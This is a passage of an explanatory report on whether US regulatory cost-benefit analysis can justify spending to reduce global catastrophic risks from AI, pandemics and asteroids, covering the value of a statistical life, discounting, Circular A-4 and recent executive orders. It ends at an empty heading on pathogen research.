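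This suggests that experts expect ordinary precautions to reduce a risk by more than a few per cent. But catastrophic harm in this survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, and precautions that prevent a disaster of that size might not prevent one that kills billions. Dangerous capabilities were among the five that stayed above 10%. One expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explained that such capabilities emerge as AI systems grow, which makes them hard to predict and control even with safety measures.

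The other approach is to break the effect into steps. For the $10 billion of AI spending, suppose that 30% of the catastrophes AI might cause come from technical faults that research could fix. Suppose also that the money has a 10% chance of producing a fix that nobody would otherwise have found in time, and that companies have a 50% chance of using it. These numbers are invented, but with Ord's AI risk of 1.05% a decade they give

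$$1.05\% \times 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.016\text{pp}$$

The three guesses together imply a cut in risk of about 0.016 percentage points, ten times the break-even cut of about 0.0016. Halving all three still leaves 0.002 percentage points, slightly above break-even. Researchers could find evidence for some of the steps, for example by checking how often AI companies have adopted safety methods that outsiders developed, but they would learn much less about the 30%.

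The work might also achieve nothing, because companies might have paid for the same research themselves or a rival that ignores it might build the dangerous system. Shulman and Thornley describe a "winner's curse" in AI development, in which those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a risky system. Safety research helps little if they don't read it.

Efforts to reduce risk could also increase it. Methods that make AI more reliable also make it more useful, so companies may deploy it sooner and more widely, and people may trust a system too much after it passes an imperfect safety test. In biodefence, researchers who study dangerous pathogens sometimes let them escape. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures they list.

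Suppose the package either lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1pp or raises it by the same amount. For the expected benefits to cover the costs, a government would have to be at least 81% confident that the package helps on the cautious inputs, or 60% on the current ones. Officials can make the package more likely to help by dropping the programmes most likely to do harm. It is hard to see how better masks or wastewater monitoring could start a pandemic, but research that involves handling the most lethal viruses needs closer review.

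### The value of a statistical life and the income limit

The VSL comes mostly from workers who face separate risks of death of around 1 in 10,000. The average American's 1% risk of dying in a global catastrophe this decade is 100 times larger. At $14.2 million per life, removing that risk would be worth $142,000 to each person, well above a year's GDP per person.

The figure isn't absurd, since people take on debts larger than a year's income, usually to buy a house. But the formula must fail for large enough risks, because the sum it produces rises in proportion to the risk and incomes are limited. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) reports that estimates of the VSL range from three to ten times a person's lifetime consumption. With a ratio of six, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 6% of lifetime consumption. Removing a one-in-six risk is worth all of it, which nobody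 would pay because they would have nothing left to live on.

The more people pay, the more they value each remaining dollar, so the amount they would actually pay falls further below what the formula gives. The gap is still small for a 1% risk of death. Martin and Pindyck calculate that, with the same ratio of six, people would pay as much to avoid that risk as to avoid losing at least 5% of their consumption.

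The package wouldn't remove the whole 1% in any case. A 0.1pp cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800, which is smaller than the 1-in-1,000 yearly reduction that EPA treats as the upper end for its own rules. The package costs about $1,200 per person, spread over ten years. Multiplying $14.2 million by 330 million people would put the price of losing every American at $4,700 trillion, or nearly 170 years of the country's output. The income limit is a serious objection to that calculation, but it has little force against a payment of $1,200.

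Models that apply the income limit also produce large estimates. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) finds that people would give up 10% or more of their annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because pandemics can also shrink the economy.

### Deaths that come together

Suppose each resident of a town of 1,000 people runs a separate 1% risk of death, so about ten will die. In a second town of the same size, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 99% chance that nobody does. Each resident faces the same danger in both towns and would presumably pay the same to escape it, so the VSL implies that eliminating the risk is worth $142 million in either town.

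Some people think the second town's risk is worse. If everyone dies at once, the town's families, schools and traditions end too, and nobody is left to carry on what the residents cared about. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would also leave about 3 billion survivors, many of them bereaved and probably much poorer. Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't include the survivors' losses.

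There are reasons to count the deaths for less. The first town will almost certainly have about ten grieving families, while the second will probably have none. People may also value surviving a catastrophe less if almost everyone they know would die in it, and so be willing to pay less to survive.

For a disaster with billions of survivors, the reasons for giving each death more weight than an ordinary death seem stronger than the reasons for giving it less, but nobody has a well-supported multiplier in either direction. The package's benefits would still cover its costs if a death in a catastrophe counted for somewhat less than an ordinary one. It would have to count for at least about a fifth as much on the current inputs, and at least 62% as much on the cautious inputs.

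### Paying to avert several catastrophes

Agencies usually assess each policy separately. Martin and Pindyck show that this can lead to wrong decisions when the policies are very large. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a known future date, and each would halve consumption. People can avert either one by giving up 35% of their consumption, both now and later. Their wellbeing in each period is minus one divided by their consumption, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 2.

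| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting either catastrophe alone is worth up to 40% of consumption and costs 35%. An agency that assessed the two policies separately would approve both, but people do best by averting only one.

The second policy is worth less because a catastrophe does less harm to people who have escaped the other one. Leaving costs aside, averting one catastrophe raises later consumption from 0.25 to 0.5, which improves wellbeing by 2. Averting the other as well raises it from 0.5 to 1, which improves wellbeing by only 1. Averting both is therefore worth 60% of consumption instead of 80%. After giving up 40% for the first policy, people would pay only a third of what remains for the second:

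$$\frac{0.60 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 0.33$$

That is just under the 35% cost. Many small policies can cause the same problem. Suppose there are many minor catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Society should avert 17 of them if risk aversion is 2, but only six if it is 4.

Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real dangers, using numbers they describe as very rough. With a risk aversion of 2, society should avert a deadly new virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With a risk aversion of 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism or storms, even though averting either one alone would be worth more than it costs.

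A $400 billion package costs about 0.14% of GDP a year, and for a policy this small the usual rule works unless society is also averting other large catastrophes. Their result implies that if society had already averted the five dangers worth averting at a risk aversion of 2, any further small project would need benefits of about 1.45 times its cost. The package would pass, since its benefit-cost ratio is 1.6 on the cautious inputs. At a risk aversion of 4, after society had averted the four dangers worth averting, the required ratio would be about 4.8. The package would then fail on the cautious inputs and only just pass on the current ones.

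No government is close to eliminating new viruses or nuclear terrorism, so the bar today is much nearer to 1. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to spend several per cent of GDP on AI safety and then make the same case for pandemics and climate change. The result also mostly concerns catastrophes that make people poorer. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* points out that a fall in consumption is only a marginal loss to each person, while those who die lose everything, so averting deaths is worth much more than averting an equal percentage fall in consumption.

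### Unlimited losses and tiny probabilities

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman described a situation in which cost-benefit analysis gives no finite answer. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, a 1-in-100 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on without end. If wellbeing is again minus one divided by consumption, each outcome is a tenth as likely as the one before and about ten times as bad. Each adds roughly the same amount to the expected loss, so the total is infinite.

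Weitzman called his general result the dismal theorem. It requires a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. He thought climate change might have one, because scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming. If it does, society would be willing to give up almost everything to protect the future.

Martin and Pindyck's model breaks down in a similar way. An earlier version, in *Averting Catastrophes* (2014), includes catastrophes that each destroy about 40% of consumption on average. With a risk aversion of 2 and the model's usual assumptions about growth and discounting, the expected loss is finite only if such catastrophes happen less often than once every 50 years.

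The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if the second condition were true. If they did, they would give up nearly all they own to reduce a minuscule chance of a fatal asteroid strike. Weitzman accepted that the losses must have some limit and suggested tying it to something like the VSL, but he warned that the answer would depend heavily on the limit analysts chose.

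An analysis based on the VSL already limits how much harm it can count. Even with the inflated total of $4,700 trillion for the deaths of all Americans, avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of those deaths is worth $4.7 million, which the federal government could easily afford. Very small probabilities dominate a calculation only when the possible harm has no limit or an extremely high one, as it does for a longtermist who counts trillions of future lives. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who persuades a victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward, even though the promise is almost certainly false.

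A risk of around 1% a decade is far from minuscule, and people wear seat belts against much smaller risks. The chance that the spending makes a difference is smaller, but not minuscule either. On the cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it has 1 chance in 1,600 of preventing a global catastrophe. The AI spending breaks even at only about 1 chance in 65,000, which might make some people uneasy. But even at those odds, it would lower each American's risk of death by about nine in a million, and agencies regularly put a price on changes that small.

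Ordinary regulation has the advantage of more predictable benefits. An agency that issues hundreds of safety rules can expect to save roughly the number of lives it predicted, because the errors tend to average out. A government that bought the $400 billion package would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe this decade, and it might never know if it had. That makes the package harder to defend to voters who want to see results. The difference is much smaller for an individual taxpayer, since most people who pay for safer roads would not have died on the old ones.

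## Would US regulatory review, as it works now, count these benefits?

An agency that follows the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 can count the American lives a rule might save from even an unlikely catastrophe. Two executive orders from 2025 make such a rule harder to issue and may give officials grounds to ignore its benefits. The larger obstacle is that review covers only rules an agency has chosen to propose, whereas Shulman and Thornley's package is almost entirely spending and diplomacy.

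### Decisions that never reach OIRA

Nobody has to show that the benefits justify the costs when Congress sets budgets for vaccines, pathogen monitoring and AI safety research, when the Senate votes on a treaty, or when the president decides whether nuclear missiles stay on hair-trigger alert. Executive Order 12866 also exempts most rules about military and foreign affairs from regulatory review.

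The review process doesn't require an agency to regulate, even where it could. Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that this is the main reason cost-benefit analysis has had so little influence on catastrophic risks. He thinks many precautions would pass the existing test, but the test is applied only after an agency has picked its priorities. To regulate, an agency must gather evidence, answer public comments, satisfy OIRA and defend the rule in court, but it has to do almost none of this if it ignores the danger. Outsiders can petition an agency to act, but judges usually defer to one that refuses.

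This arrangement would work well if agencies proposed every rule they could, because OIRA would stop the ones that cost too much. Livermore doubts that they do, because agency leaders don't earn more when their agencies' powers grow, and new rules bring lawsuits and hostile hearings. Responsibility is also unclear. Many agencies share the work on pandemics, and when Livermore wrote in 2022, no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI or bioengineering.

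OIRA has sometimes pushed agencies to do more. Under George W. Bush, its head, John Graham, sent a dozen public "prompt letters" asking agencies to consider particular measures. One urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with trans fat labels. Livermore wants OIRA to do something similar for catastrophes by leading a government-wide search for precautions whose benefits exceed their costs. The search would include research subsidies and new laws as well as regulations. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) proposes that agencies send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the extreme risks in their field and ideas for reducing them.

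Either proposal would bring calculations like Shulman and Thornley's to officials who could use them. Congress would still have to provide the money, including money for the review itself, because OIRA is already short of staff, according to Livermore.

The 2025 extension of review to most independent agencies exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. OIRA can now demand a better analysis of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission safety rule, or block the rule, but it still can't make the commission write a safety rule.

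### What the 2003 circular asks for

The 2003 circular tells agencies to estimate the expected value of a rule's benefits and, where possible, to show how likely different outcomes are. A worst-case estimate is usually not enough, because agencies can't calculate an expected value from it. When data are scarce, agencies can ask experts for probabilities. If the science is too uncertain even for that, they can describe several scenarios without giving probabilities.

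For a rule with economic effects of at least $1 billion a year, an agency must analyse the uncertainty formally, using probabilities. OMB listed this requirement among the main changes when it introduced the circular, and warned agencies that it could return a rule because of faults in the analysis. For an AI rule of that size, officials would have to show how the result changes across the range between Ord's forecast and the superforecasters', rather than simply choose one.

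An agency that uses break-even analysis for an important benefit should also describe the benefit, explain why it has no dollar value, and judge whether it is large enough to affect the decision. A rule can therefore pass even if its quantified benefits are smaller than its costs.

Phillips-Robins quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who say that numerical probabilities for pandemics or nuclear war are misleading and that people can discuss such events only through stories. Phillips-Robins replies, borrowing from Milton Friedman, that people act as if they had probabilities even when they refuse to state them. Someone who takes the New York subway to work has in effect judged that the chance of a terrorist attack that day is negligible, and a regulator who leaves a dangerous technology alone has made a similar judgement.

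This reply shows that officials can't avoid judging the risk, but not how to judge it accurately. Phillips-Robins accepts that numbers are a weak basis for policy when the benefits come from reducing a very small chance of a huge loss, and wants agencies to give a written justification as well. He also notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

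Other parts of the circular limit how much a catastrophe counts:

- The main analysis covers benefits to US citizens and residents. If an agency looks at effects abroad, it reports them separately.
- Agencies must use the 3% and 7% discount rates even when a rule affects later generations, though they may add a calculation at a lower rate.
- The default is risk neutrality, which means that a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000.

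Shulman and Thornley's main calculation stays within all three limits.

### The 2023 edition

The Biden administration rewrote Circular A-4 in 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) traces how the text changed between April and November of that year.

| Subject | 2003 edition | Final 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7% | 2%, with lower rates for the distant future |
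| Effects on foreigners abroad | reported separately | part of the main analysis in some cases |
| Uncertain losses | valued at their average | severe losses get extra weight |

According to the National Law Review, OMB dropped the 7% discount rate to reflect advances in economics. A page from the American Economic Association lists the long-term rates, which fall from 2% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects in 2164 to 2172. Economists support the decline because nobody knows what discount rates will be that far ahead.

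The extra weight on severe losses comes from risk aversion, which the 2023 edition set at 1.4. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people lose half of their consumption. Under the 2003 default, this counts as a loss of 0.5%. With a risk aversion of 1.4, people would give up about 0.8% of their consumption to avoid the risk. The adjustment matters most for the worst disasters. If the possible loss is nine-tenths of consumption, the figures are 0.9% and 3.7%.

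The April draft also mentioned catastrophic risk directly, in a footnote that encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving such a risk might impose costs on future generations. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) welcomed the footnote. Their organisation, the Institute for Law & AI, also asked OMB to make clear that "important" and "likely" effects include very improbable catastrophes, and to allow a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. Allowing a zero rate would have brought back the problem of almost unlimited spending on later generations, which Shulman and Thornley tried to avoid.

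Febrizio and colleagues report that the 2023 edition of Circular A-4 applied to new proposals from March 2024 and to all other final rules from January 2025. President Trump then ordered OMB to revoke it, which OMB did in February 2025. The 2003 edition has been the official guidance since then, but reformers still want to change it. In February 2026, Cordes, a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, published a qualified case for updating the 2003 edition in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

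### How much did the revocation matter?

The return to higher discount rates makes little difference to the value of preventing a danger in the next decade. Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth $1.27 trillion before discounting, on their cautious inputs. The table compares the discounted value of that sum if the benefits arrive in ten years and if they arrive in a hundred.

| Discount rate | Value today if benefits arrive in 10 years | Value today if benefits arrive in 100 years |
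|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,042 billion | $175 billion |
| 3% | $945 billion | $66 billion |
| 7% | $646 billion | $1.5 billion |

A $400 billion package passes at each discount rate if the benefits come in ten years, and fails at each rate if they come in a hundred. Raising the rate from 2% to 3% lowers the value of the ten-year benefits by only 9%. The hundred-year benefits are worth 120 times as much at 2% as at 7%. Their value at 2% is slightly lower than it would be under the 2023 edition, which uses lower rates for the distant future.

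The treatment of foreigners matters far more in the short run. The package would be expected to save 5 million people, only 181,500 of them Americans, so counting everyone equally multiplies its benefits by more than 27. Even if a foreign death counted for only a tenth as much as an American one, the benefits would more than triple. A US agency might then have been able to justify much more expensive precautions under the 2023 edition, provided it could show that a global analysis was appropriate in this case.

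### Ten old rules for each new one

Executive Order 14192, which revoked the 2023 edition, separately requires an agency that proposes a rule to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal (Federal Register, 2025). The savings from those repeals must offset the new rule's costs. Since fiscal year 2026, OMB has also had to cap the total cost that each agency's new rules and repeals can add each year. The order applies to guidance documents and policy statements as well as formal regulations.

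None of these limits takes benefits into account. Suppose a rule costs companies $50 million a year and prevents expected deaths, a benefit valued at $500 million a year. The rule has net benefits of $450 million a year under Executive Order 12866, but only its $50 million cost counts under Executive Order 14192.

The agency would also need permanent savings to offset that cost. OIRA's method treats rules as permanent and uses a 7% discount rate, so the present value of the $50 million yearly cost is about $714 million. Repealing a requirement that would have cost companies $50 million once would offset only $3.5 million a year. If the repealed rules had benefits, the public would lose those too.

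A reasonable argument for a limit on costs is that it gives agencies an incentive to review old rules, which they otherwise have little reason to do. When Barack Obama ordered a similar review of old rules, without the ten-for-one requirement, agencies found several hundred possible changes that promised billions of dollars in savings, according to Livermore. But under the 2025 version, a rule that prevents a pandemic uses up as much of the limit as a rule that costs the same and achieves nothing.

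Several exceptions could help a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe. The order exempts regulations that concern military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs functions, and OMB's director can exempt others. A rule can also exceed the agency's limit if a law requires it. These exceptions seem to matter in practice. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* counts 64 rules in the administration's 2026 plans, 25 deregulatory and 12 regulatory. The other 27 are exempt, not significant or in another category. The institute, which favours free markets, suspects that some of these 27 expand the government's role.

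A rule against engineered pathogens could plausibly qualify as a homeland security rule, and a rule on dangerous AI as a national security rule. Either would then be exempt from the ten-for-one requirement. But officials must agree that a rule qualifies, so one that the White House dislikes could face the full requirement.

### Is a 1% risk "highly unlikely"?

Executive Order 14303, from May 2025, covers the scientific evidence behind agency decisions. Under the order, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios only "where required by law or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action" (*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, Federal Register, 2025). The order gives no percentage for "highly unlikely".

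An official who wanted to exclude a catastrophe could point out that most people would call a 1% chance over ten years highly unlikely. As one of its examples, the order also criticises a standard worst-case climate scenario for assuming that the world will burn more coal than it may be able to mine. A disaster that kills 5 billion people can look like a similarly extreme assumption.

The order's rules on evidence give this official a stronger argument. They call for science that is reproducible and "structured for falsifiability", and for officials to consider study design, replication and peer review when they weigh evidence. A forecast of AI catastrophe meets those standards poorly, because nobody can repeat the event and a 1% forecast for the next decade will be hard to disprove whether or not the catastrophe happens.

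An official who wanted to include the catastrophe could argue that the order is aimed at decisions based on a worst case, whereas an expected-value calculation gives a 1% risk only 1% of the weight of a certainty. In one of the order's examples, the National Marine Fisheries Service based its opinion on a projection of the right whale population that it believed was "very likely" wrong, and an appeals court overturned the opinion. The limit also applies to scenarios that are highly unlikely "and" overly precautionary, so a low probability alone may not be enough to exclude one. Elsewhere the order directs officials to state how likely their scenarios are and to carry the uncertainty through their models, as a good expected-value analysis does.

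The order's exceptions also help. A global catastrophe is surely pertinent to a rule meant to prevent one, just as fire is pertinent to a building code even though most buildings never burn down. For actions involving national or homeland security, the order applies only as far as the agency's head decides. OMB's director can also waive the order for good cause.

The argument for including the 1% risk is stronger, but a court may never have to decide. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, and each agency's head chooses a senior political appointee to oversee complaints about violations. Officials who doubt that a risk is real therefore have wide discretion to leave it out. Congress could remove most of that discretion by legally requiring an agency to consider low-probability catastrophes, since the order makes an exception for anything the law requires.

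### When agencies leave benefits out

Critics say agencies are already ignoring benefits that are much easier to measure. Farber, an environmental law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) that the Trump administration's agencies seem to overlook key benefits of the rules they are repealing, and that this leads to bad decisions. He also calls EPA's claim of huge savings from its repeals "a house of cards" in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026).

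The administration says it is deregulating because federal rules impose massive costs, hold back growth and innovation, and make the country less competitive. EPA has stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its air pollution rules prevent. Its stated reason is that its earlier estimates for fine particles and ozone suggested more certainty than the science could support.

Those estimates were uncertain, but under the 2003 circular, an agency should handle uncertainty by showing the range. If costs appear in dollars and benefits do not, readers can easily treat the benefits as zero. The precedent is worrying for anyone who wants agencies to count the benefits of preventing catastrophes. Decades of health studies link air pollution to early deaths, while the evidence on AI catastrophe consists mostly of forecasts and arguments. An agency that applied EPA's standard consistently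 would therefore give no dollar value to preventing an AI catastrophe.

### A gene-synthesis rule goes through review

Suppose the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wants every company that sells synthetic DNA in the US to check its orders for dangerous sequences and verify who its customers are. Suppose also that this would cost $50 million a year.

HHS would first need a law giving it power over these companies. If it relied on a vague old statute, opponents could invoke the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to authorise the most important regulations clearly. The rule would be safer from such a challenge if Congress had explicitly ordered it. According to Phillips-Robins, Congress does this for about a third of agency regulations. HHS would then have to list the rule in the government's published regulatory agenda or get separate approval from OMB's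 director. The rule would cost less than $100 million a year, but OIRA would probably still review it because it raises new policy issues.

HHS could then do a break-even analysis. The table uses HHS's central value of $14.1 million per death prevented and assumes that 4% of an epidemic's victims would be American. The last column compares the break-even cut in risk with a 0.3% yearly risk, the median expert forecast for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

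| Average deaths worldwide | American deaths | Break-even cut in yearly risk | Share of the 0.3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 0.09pp | 30% |
| 2.5 million | 100,000 | 0.0035pp | 1.2% |
| 20 million | 800,000 | 0.0004pp | 0.15% |

If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million people, screening would have to prevent about one in 85 such epidemics. This seems achievable, though screening can't stop a laboratory accident or someone who gets a pathogen without ordering DNA. If the average were only 100,000, screening would have to prevent nearly a third of them, and HHS would struggle to defend the rule.

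HHS doesn't need to count human extinction to make this argument, and it would be wise to leave the most extreme scenarios out of its main estimate. It could report them separately, along with the deaths abroad. An official who thought that Executive Order 14303 excluded those scenarios could then remove them without changing the result.

Next, under Executive Order 14192, HHS would have to find ten rules to repeal and $50 million a year in permanent savings, unless OMB accepted that the rule concerned homeland security or exempted it for another reason. If Congress had ordered the rule, HHS could issue it even if that put the agency over its cost limit. After OIRA's two reviews and a round of public comments, DNA companies could still challenge the rule in court.

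### An AI testing rule is harder

Now suppose a proposed rule would require AI companies to test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, at a cost of $2 billion a year, including the cost of any delay. It would be much less obvious which agency should act, and the rule would be expensive enough to need a formal analysis of uncertainty.

If the agency counted a catastrophe that killed five in nine Americans, and valued each life at the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million, the rule would break even if it lowered the yearly risk by about 0.00008 percentage points. That is about 1/1,400 of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies. A sceptic might put the total risk of such a catastrophe at 0.13% a decade and attribute only a tenth of it to AI. The rule would then have to remove about 1/17 of the AI risk to break even. Claiming that it would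 do so is a much stronger claim, but people could still sensibly debate it.

If officials excluded the catastrophe, the agency would have to justify the $2 billion cost by the smaller harms the rule would prevent. The rule would need to prevent about 140 American deaths a year, or equivalent damage of other kinds, such as losses from cyberattacks. The agency might be able to show this, but it would need evidence that testing prevents those harms. It could also list preventing the catastrophe as an unquantified benefit, and officials would then have to decide how much weight to give it against the $2 billion cost.

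## How have US agencies analysed rare disasters before?

US agencies already have methods for analysing unlikely catastrophes. NASA has estimated the expected loss from asteroid impacts, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used break-even analysis for rules against terrorism. How useful these calculations were depended mostly on how much the analysts knew about the probability of disaster.

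### Counting asteroids

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids and comets at least 1 km across by the end of 2008. An impact by a much larger object could cause human extinction. In 2002 the agency asked a team of scientists whether to look for smaller objects too. The team's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) compares the costs of 28 possible search systems with the harm they could prevent.

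Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact by counting objects and studying their orbits. The team sorted the hazardous ones by size and gave each a chance of 8.4 in a billion of hitting the Earth in any year. It estimated that about 8,380 of them were roughly 160 metres across, so one of that size should hit about every 14,000 years. The blast would devastate everything within about 40 km. At the Earth's average population density, counting the oceans, a circle of that size holds about 58,100 people. The expected loss from this size group is therefore

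$$8{,}380 \times \frac{8.4}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} \times 58{,}100 \approx 4 \text{ deaths a year}$$

The team made similar estimates for tsunamis and for the worldwide climate effects of the largest impacts.

| Source of harm | Expected casualties a year before any search | Expected casualties a year after the first search |
|---|---|---|
| Blast damage on land | 61 | 51 |
| Tsunamis | 182 | 156 |
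| Global climate effects | 1,011 | 88 |
| Total | about 1,250 | about 300 |

The search already under way would therefore remove about three-quarters of the risk, at a cost of about $3.5 million a year according to Britt (2003), in *NASA Report*. The remaining risk is estimated at 300 casualties a year, but it could be as low as 81 or as high as 1,105, partly because nobody knows exactly how big an asteroid must be to disrupt the world's climate.

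These figures are evidence against Jason Matheny's suggestion to spend $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. Even at $14.2 million per casualty, the Department of Transportation's current value, the remaining loss would be only about $4.3 billion a year.

### Was a bigger search worth the money?

The team started from an American VSL of $6.96 million and scaled it down to $1.6 million to reflect average world income. It added $98,000 per person for lost infrastructure. The table shows three of the systems the team considered, and the costs include ten years of operation.

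| Search system | Cost | Benefit-cost ratio after 10 years | Benefit-cost ratio after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1-metre telescope in Hawaii | $31.6 million | 131 | 234 |
| Three 4-metre telescopes in Hawaii and Chile | $233.5 million | 19 | 38 |
| A half-metre space telescope trailing Venus and a 4-metre telescope in Hawaii | $396.8 million | 11 | 23 |

Some of the team's choices inflate these ratios. The team expected most people in the path of a tsunami to escape and perhaps 10% to die, so it treated tsunami "casualties" as a stand-in for property damage. But the benefit calculation appears to value each casualty as a death. Counting only 10% of the tsunami casualties as deaths cuts the 300 expected casualties to about 155 deaths.

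The calculation also adjusts future benefits for inflation but does not discount them, so saving a life in 2100 counts as much as saving one in 2010. Leaving out the discount matters little over ten years, but over a hundred years, a 7% rate would shrink a constant stream of benefits to about a seventh of the undiscounted total.

Finally, the team counted everyone in the world. Americans were about a twentieth of the world's population, but because the team assigned a higher value to each American life, Americans accounted for about a fifth of the benefits. Counting only Americans and only the tsunami deaths lowers the benefit-cost ratio for the three large telescopes from 19 to about 2 after ten years, and from 38 to about 4 after twenty, so the benefits of the search still exceed its costs.

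The choice between a small system and a large one is closer. By the team's figures, the three large telescopes cost $202 million more than the single small one and add only $387 million of benefits over ten years, or $1.5 billion over twenty. If only American lives count, the extra benefits take more than ten years to cover the extra cost. The team favoured larger systems because it wanted to eliminate 90% of the remaining risk from objects under 1 km.

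The costs don't include deflecting an asteroid if the search finds one heading for Earth. But objects over 140 metres hit only about once in 6,000 years, so even a $10 billion mission would have an expected cost of less than $2 million a year.

### Did the asteroid analysis win the funding?

According to the summary of Carl Shulman's 2021 podcast interview, cost-benefit reasoning of this kind helped NASA get funding to look for asteroids. The history partly supports this. The study team recommended cataloguing 90% of hazardous objects larger than 140 metres. According to *NEO Survey*, a proposal for an infrared space telescope, Congress later set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects above that size by 2020. The two targets are so similar that the study very probably shaped the goal.

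NASA had adopted its 1 km target five years before the study, so the study can't have started the search. Supporters of that first search did have an expected-loss argument, which was that an impact might kill a billion people about once in a million years, an average of a thousand deaths a year. But NASA describes the purpose of the search as finding out for certain whether such an impact could happen in the next century, which doesn't require putting a dollar value on lives.

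Congress also set the goal long before NASA had the equipment to meet it. Grant Stokes, who had chaired the 2003 team, was still calling for a next-generation search system fourteen years later (Stokes 2017, *Update to determine the feasibility of enhancing the search and characterization*). NASA missed the 2020 deadline. The analysis seems to have done more to set the target than to secure the money for reaching it.

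### Terrorism and break-even analysis

Unlike asteroids, terrorists can respond to people's preparations by switching to an easier target. Large attacks are also too rare for past frequencies to be a reliable guide. DHS has used break-even analysis for many of its major rules against terrorism, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018).

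RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* tests a method on a proposed rule specifying which documents people had to show when entering the US by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere. The available data and methods weren't good enough for a full cost-benefit analysis, so this method takes a probabilistic model's estimate of the losses from terrorism and works out how much of that loss the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost.

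Suppose the rule costs $400 million a year and the model gives an average loss of $4 billion a year. To break even, the rule would have to prevent a tenth of that loss, or a fifth if the true loss is only $2 billion. Someone still has to judge whether checking documents at land borders could prevent that much, and it probably couldn't if most attackers are citizens or arrive by air.

The analysis was unlikely to stop this rule because Congress had already ordered stricter document requirements in 2004, but it could have influenced details such as which documents to accept.

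### Can almost any rule pass?

*Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis*, an article in the Rutgers Law Journal, examined the 13 most expensive types of rule that DHS issued in its first five years, those with enough economic impact to require a full analysis. Together they cost at least $4 billion a year. The article found most of the analyses "seriously incomplete" by the standards of Executive Order 12866 and OMB's guidance.

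Analysts also disagreed about the value of a life. A study commissioned by DHS suggested valuing deaths from terrorism at twice the usual $6 million to $7 million. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* describes that proposal but favors using the usual figure and adding other losses separately. This seems better, because doubling the value of a life and also adding economic disruption could count some of the same harm twice.

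An article in Slate covered the reverse of the break-even question, which is how many attacks would have to happen to justify the rise in domestic security spending. The table gives this number for the 13 DHS rules. It includes only deaths, so adding economic damage would lower the number of attacks the rules have to prevent to break even.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks to prevent at $6.5 million per death | Attacks to prevent at $13 million per death |
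|---|---|---|
| 3,000, about as many as on September 11, 2001 | one every 5 years | one every 10 years |
| 100 | 6 a year | 3 a year |
| 10 | 62 a year | 31 a year |

The counterterrorism rules look reasonable if they are expected to prevent another September 11 every few years, but wasteful if they are expected to stop only small attacks. An analyst who can choose which attack to assume can therefore make nearly any rule pass a cost-benefit test.

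This problem is much worse for global catastrophes, because lowering the yearly risk by less than a thousandth of a percentage point can justify spending billions of dollars. No study could detect an effect that small, so a supporter can always claim a programme achieves it. The low threshold is a good reason to take a proposal seriously, but the supporter must still explain how the programme would prevent a catastrophe.

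Break-even analysis can also count against a policy. The IADC Lexicon reproduces an example from a 2010 DHS glossary in which a security policy would have to reduce the probability of an attack by two orders of magnitude, or 99%, to cover its cost. Officials in the example think this is unlikely and reject the policy. The example only illustrates the term, but it shows how the method should work. Officials state the required effect and then say whether they believe the policy can produce it.

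### Research on dangerous pathogens

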